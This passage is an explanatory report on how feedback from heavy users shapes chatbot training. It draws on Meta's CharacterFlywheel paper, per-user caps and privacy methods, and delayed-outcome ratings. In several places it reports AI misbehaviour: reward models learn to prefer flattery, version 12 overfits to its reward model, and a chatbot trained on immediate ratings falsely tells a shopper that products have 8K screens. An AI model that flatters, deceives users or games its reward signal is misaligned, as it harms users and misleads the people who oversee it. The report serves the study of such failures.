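The two causes may also reinforce each other. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, people felt increasingly understood by the affirming chatbot over three weeks, and by the end they were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral chatbot (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with others. If some of them went on to use such a chatbot more, a preference for affirming replies that most people share would have helped make them heavy users, whose feedback counts for more.

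## Limiting the weight of heavy users in training, 2026

A developer who thinks a few users have too much influence can give their feedback less weight or use it more cautiously. OpenAI's changes after the GPT-4o update mostly added checks before a release, while Meta has published more detail about how it handles feedback during training. The March 2026 paper *CharacterFlywheel* covers 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta aimed to increase how often and how much people chatted, so the product is closer to a companion app than ChatGPT is.

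### Four biases in users' reactions

Meta trained its main reward model on annotators' choices between pairs of replies. In a small study, the smaller models that predict a thumbs up and continued chatting (another message within ten minutes) agreed closely with the main model, so they contained information about quality. But the team also found four biases.

| Bias | What users did | What the reward model learned |
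|---|---|---|
| Delayed feedback | Ignored early clarifying replies and gave a thumbs up to the final, concrete answer | To prefer long answers to clarifying questions |
| Endings | Gave a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good-night wishes are common | To prefer flattery |
| Type of conversation | Gave different ratios of positive to negative ratings in, for example, romantic role-play and image generation | To recognise the type of conversation instead of judging the reply |
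| Context | Showed satisfaction or annoyance earlier in the conversation | To score the earlier mood instead of the latest reply |

The bias toward endings fits the pattern on Meta AI, where users often gave hearts when saying goodbye. *CharacterFlywheel* compares it to ChatGPT's sycophancy problem.

All of these biases can arise even if everyone rates equally often. If every user gave one thumbs up, and most gave it while saying good night, the reward model would still learn to score good-night wishes higher. Limits on heavy users would therefore leave much of the problem in place.

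As at Chai, giving every reply to a message the same bonus does no harm when the reward model only compares those replies. A bias toward one type of conversation matters if a reply can change the type, for example by flirting with someone who asked about homework, or if a developer compares scores across conversations. Meta ran into a version of the second problem with its main reward model, which gave lower scores in long conversations. When the team picked training prompts with low average scores, expecting them to be the hardest, it got four times too many role-play and romantic prompts, even though no user had rated anything. It switched to prompts on which the scores of different replies varied most.

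### What went wrong with version 12

Meta compared each version with the previous one in two ways. Before a release, it calculated a win rate, the share of prompts on which a reward model preferred the new version's reply. Afterwards, it measured the breadth and depth of engagement in a seven-day live test. Breadth is how regularly the average user chatted, and depth is how much people chatted if they chatted at all. Depth is an average of totals such as messages sent, so a few heavy users can change it substantially.

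| Version | Win rate, internal testers' conversations | Win rate, users' conversations | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 63.7% | 66.5% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 43.7% | 70.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 57.3% | 58.8% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 57.3% | 68.1% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 50.3% | 55.7% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Version 12 had the highest win rate of any version on users' conversations, but it was the only one after the public launch to reduce depth. The team concluded that training had overfitted the model to the reward model. The model's replies had become unlike those the reward model was trained on, so their high scores were unreliable. The team now aims for win rates of about 60 percent and treats anything above 65 percent as a warning.

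But versions 11 and 14 also exceeded 65 percent, and both did well with users. The gap between the two win rates, which the team also monitors, better separates the failure from the successes. It was 27 points for version 12 and at most 11 for the other versions in the table. With only one clear failure, there isn't much evidence for either rule.

*CharacterFlywheel* cites the failure of version 12 as one reason not to train directly on users' reactions. But it does not report that version 12 was trained on thumbs or continued chatting, and the inflated win rate came from a reward model based on annotators' choices. The failure shows that a model can overfit to any learned score. The four biases are a stronger argument against training on thumbs in particular.

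### Ranking replies instead of training on the signal

Meta kept the thumbs-up and continuation models but now uses them only to help rank candidate replies. For each message taken from real traffic, a model writes several replies, and the reward models pick the best. If that reply scores high enough, the next version is trained to imitate it.

Reinforcement learning can shift a model toward replies that exploit a fault in the signal, whereas ranking, as at Chai, can only select from replies that existing models already write. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is extremely flattering, the model writes eight replies to each message, and the signal always ranks extreme flattery first. Extremely flattering replies will make up only 0.8 percent of the selected examples.

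Repeating the process weakens this protection. If the next version writes extremely flattering replies 0.8 percent of the time, a second round of selection raises the rate to about 6 percent and a third to about 40 percent. The rate should rise much more slowly at Meta, because the users' signals only supplement the annotators' reward model. But a company that releases a new version every month or two can complete many rounds.

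### A limit per character but not per user

Meta uses only part of its traffic for training. It removes near-duplicate prompts, then limits each character to at most 3 percent of the conversations and requires at least 10 percent of the samples to be first turns. It also balances the sample by language, conversation length and the user's purpose. Meta gives "power user retention" as one reason for including long conversations.

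*CharacterFlywheel* describes no limit on how much data can come from one person. Its limit per character is a poor substitute, because a sample of a million conversations could still include 30,000 with the same character, and a few devoted users could in principle supply a large part of those.

Heavy users can also influence the model without rating anything, because their messages serve as training prompts. In a live test, a model trained on prompts from the latest version's traffic achieved 10.6 percent more depth than one trained on older prompts. This gives Meta good reason to keep training on recent traffic, much of which comes from the people who chat most.

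A model can pick up a style as well as a topic from its training prompts. In one experiment, the team removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so emojis could no longer earn a higher score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The team attributes this to the model imitating the earlier part of the conversation. An affectionate style could spread the same way if many training prompts came from affectionate conversations, and limiting ratings per user would not prevent it.

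### One vote per person

The most direct remedy for unequal feedback is to give each person the same total weight. Instead of averaging the reward model's error over all ratings, a developer can average over each person's ratings first and then over people:

(1/N) × sum over users of [(1/n) × sum of the errors on that user's ratings]

where N is the number of users and n the number of ratings from the user in question. Someone with 30 ratings then counts as much as someone with one, but each of the 30 has only a thirtieth of the weight.

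Privacy researchers have developed practical ways to limit each person's effect on training, because a model can't reveal much about someone whose data barely affected it. *Mind the Privacy Unit!* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested one such method on language models. Each training step draws a random group of users rather than a random group of records. It averages the changes to the model that each user's records call for, limits the size of each user's average, and then combines the averages. Adding random noise hides any individual's remaining effect. A developer who wants only to equalize users' influence can leave out the noise.

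*Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to choices between replies. The method also removes outliers. It always ignores a user if the changes based on that user's choices are close to those of fewer than half the users in the group. This reduces the noise needed for privacy, but it could completely exclude a minority with distinctive preferences, whether they are people who want flattery or students who need to hear about Pell Grants. In the experiments, every user contributed the same number of comparisons, either 10 or 50, so the results don't show how the method affects heavy users.

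### A cap on ratings per person

A per-user cap is simpler, because the developer just discards each person's ratings beyond a fixed number. In the earlier example, the 2 percent of users who give 30 ratings each, against one from everyone else, supply 38 percent of the feedback. With a cap of five, their share becomes

(0.02 × 5) / (0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × 1) = 0.10 / 1.08 ≈ 9 percent.

| Cap on ratings per person | Group's feedback share | Ratings kept |
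|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 100% |
| 10 | 17% | 75% |
| 5 | 9% | 68% |
| 2 | 4% | 65% |
| 1 | 2% | 63% |

With a cap of five, the group must like a reply 9.8 times as much as everyone else dislikes it to outweigh them, compared with 1.63 times without a cap. The cap shrinks the dataset by a third but raises the effective number of users out of 100 from about 13 to about 79.

*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to producing private data, suggests setting the cap at the median number of records per user and then adjusting it. The median in this example is one, so each person would contribute at most one record. Records that belong to several people, such as group chats, make it harder to choose which records to keep because each one counts toward the cap of everyone involved. *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (2025) offers an algorithm that keeps as many of these shared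 records as it can without exceeding anyone's cap.

The effect of a cap on ratings per user depends as much on the period it covers as on the number it allows. Someone who gives 30 ratings over a year averages 2.5 a month, so a cap of five per month might never affect them. A company that retrains every month must count ratings across all its datasets to limit that person to five in total.

A developer also has to choose which of each user's ratings to keep. Chua and colleagues compared five selection rules on a collection of emails and got the best results by keeping each person's longest emails. A similar rule for chatbot feedback could bring back some of the imbalance by favouring ratings from long conversations, whereas choosing ratings at random avoids this.

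The best precedent for limiting the weight of heavy users is YouTube's recommendation system, described in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016). According to hardikp's *Deep Neural Networks for Youtube Recommendations (Paper Summary)* (2017), the system trained on a fixed number of examples per user so that a small group of very active people would not dominate, and this improved its performance with live users. This shows that such limits can work at a very large scale, although choosing videos is a different task from writing replies to a lonely user.

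### Companionship prompts

Limiting a group's share of all feedback does much less to limit its share of feedback on the conversations it has most often. Suppose that 80 percent of the ratings from the 2 percent concern companionship, compared with 2 percent of everyone else's. These numbers are also invented. Among ratings on companionship prompts, the group's share is

(0.60 × 0.80) / (0.60 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.02) = 0.480 / 0.4996 ≈ 96 percent.

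With one vote per person, it is

(0.02 × 0.80) / (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.02) = 0.016 / 0.0356 ≈ 45 percent.

| Weighting | Group's share of all feedback | Companionship's share of all feedback | Group's share on companionship prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rating counts | 38% | 32% | 96% |
| Cap of 5 ratings per person | 9% | 9% | 80% |
| One vote per person | 2% | 3.6% | 45% |

Even with a cap of five, a reward model that takes the conversation as input would therefore learn what to prefer on companionship prompts mostly from the group. With one vote per person, the group's preferred reply would still win on those prompts if its members liked it about 1.2 times as much as the others disliked it. Across all prompts, they would have to like it 49 times as much as the others disliked it.

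Giving everyone a separate vote for each type of conversation would not help. Out of every 100 users, the two in the group would each have a full vote on companionship, but only about two of the other 98 would have rated a companionship reply, so the group would have just over half of the companionship votes.

If a developer balanced feedback by type of conversation, reducing companionship from 32 percent of the feedback to 3.6 percent without limiting individuals, the group's share of all feedback would fall from 38 to about 14 percent. This would help stop a preference for affection from affecting replies about code or tax returns. But the group would still supply 96 percent of the feedback on companionship prompts, because balancing changes how much each type of conversation counts, not who rates it.

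Meta sometimes samples conversations to match the original traffic, in which heavy users already count for more. A developer that wants to represent users equally has to base its sampling targets on how many people have each type of conversation.

It may be reasonable for the people who have most of the companionship conversations to have the most say in them, because they know what such conversations are like and a majority that wants help with other tasks, such as spreadsheets, has little reason to overrule them. But the replies they approve of could harm them, or harm someone who turns to the chatbot once after a bereavement, and changing how much each user's approval counts cannot detect that harm. It also cannot stop a model from learning to treat exploitable users differently, as happened in the 2024 simulation, where everyone's ratings already counted equally.

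### Rewarding later outcomes

Another remedy is to ask people to rate a chatbot's advice after they have seen the result. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with chatbots that advised simulated customers on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, only the chatbot could see the features of three products. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought an unsuitable product scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

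When the chatbot was trained on ratings given straight after the conversation, customers' satisfaction rose but their actual benefit fell below zero, meaning the average customer would have been better off buying nothing. In one example, it told a customer who needed an 8K screen that two of the products had one, although none did. Liang and colleagues then had another model simulate what happened after the purchase and showed the result to the simulated customer before asking for a rating. With these delayed ratings, satisfaction and actual benefit rose together, and the chatbot told the customer that no product had an 8K screen. Training on delayed ratings also improved both measures in a study with real participants.

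The method works because a chatbot can change what customers expect from a product but not the product itself. Emotional support has no equally clear result to check. A model can easily simulate a customer discovering that a screen has the wrong resolution, but it would have difficulty predicting whether a reassuring reply will make a lonely person more or less likely to call a friend.

Real outcomes take time to appear and are hard to trace to particular replies. If someone receives 1,000 replies in a month and then answers one question about how they are doing, the developer has one label for all 1,000. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that serve users' well-being, notes that companies rarely measure longer-term outcomes and that turning them into frequent training signals is difficult. Unlike thumbs buttons, though, a monthly question counts each person who answers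 once, however much they chat.

Continued use is easy to track, but it is a poor sign of whether an AI companion benefits its users. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), people who used AI companions more intensively at the start tended to use them more later, and this continued use was associated with lower well-being. Early use had only small indirect associations with later well-being (−0.02 to −0.03) and no significant direct association. The study can't rule out that people kept using their companions because they were already becoming unhappier. Still, a developer who treated a user's return after a month as proof of benefit would be rewarding behavior that may accompany harm.

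### What the limits would cost

Heavy users may know more about a product than other users because they have seen more of its mistakes, and they may be better at explaining those mistakes. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* found that adding data from active users with niche tastes to a recommender system improved recommendations for a random sample of people more than adding data from the same number of users of any other kind. This is partly because each active user contributes more data. But on two of the three datasets, active users with mainstream tastes contributed nearly as much data as those with niche tastes and improved recommendations less.

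The same study compared equal weight per person with weight in proportion to activity. Equal weight gave better recommendations on Gowalla, a location-sharing network, while weight by activity did as well or slightly better on Yelp reviews and Amazon books. A developer can also choose a weighting between these two by raising each person's number of ratings to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, people who give 30 ratings each count about 5.5 times as much as those who give one, and as a group they account for 10 percent of the total weight. A cap of five ratings per person gives a similar result but discards the ratings above the cap.

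The performance lost to a cap depends on how tight the cap is. Chua and colleagues trained a small language model on emails from the energy company Enron, where half the senders had written no more than two emails and one had written 5,049. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts new text better. Without added noise, perplexity was 23.0 with a cap of two emails per sender, 19.9 with a cap of five and 19.5 with a cap of ten. The total number of emails and the median per sender imply that a cap of five kept at most 27 percent of the emails. Raising the cap from two to five therefore helped much more than raising it from five to ten, at least for predicting emails.

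Replacing users' feedback with another language model's judgments might avoid the problem, but Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) present evidence in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that this would lose information. They collected 1,000 cases in which real users had complained about or corrected a reply, and asked two models to improve the reply with and without the user's comment. The larger model fixed the fault in 89 percent of cases with the comment and 70 percent without it. The smaller model did so in 53 percent with the comment and 26 percent without it.

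They then selected the cases where only the reply written with the comment had fixed the problem, and used a stronger model to judge which of the two replies was better. It chose the corrected reply only 34 percent of the time for the larger model and 54 percent for the smaller one. In a related test with errors the researchers had planted, the judge seemed to give too much weight to improvements in style. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that this bias explains why earlier research, such as that of Liu, Zhang and Choi, found users' feedback of so little use.

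The figures for real conversations are uncertain because another model judged whether each problem had been fixed, and its judgments agreed only weakly with a human's (0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was much higher for the planted errors, at 0.81, and the judge chose the corrected reply 55 percent of the time for the larger model and 81 percent for the smaller one. The researchers used the comments only to revise replies and did not test whether training on them produces a better model.

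These comments were complaints and corrections, not the approval that makes a model sycophantic. In tests with planted errors, a comment that explained how to fix the problem raised the larger model's success rate by 9 points, while a comment that only said the reply was wrong raised it by 3. A thumbs down contains no more information than a comment that only says the reply was wrong. A developer could therefore put a tight cap on each person's thumbs ratings and continued chatting but keep more of their written corrections, including those from heavy users.

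But not every correction should change a shared model. A model that sorted the real comments classified only 48 percent as applying to everyone who might ask the same question. A request to make a pasta recipe vegan, for example, reflects one person's diet and shouldn't affect the recipe the next person gets. A wish for a warmer companion may likewise belong in that user's own settings.
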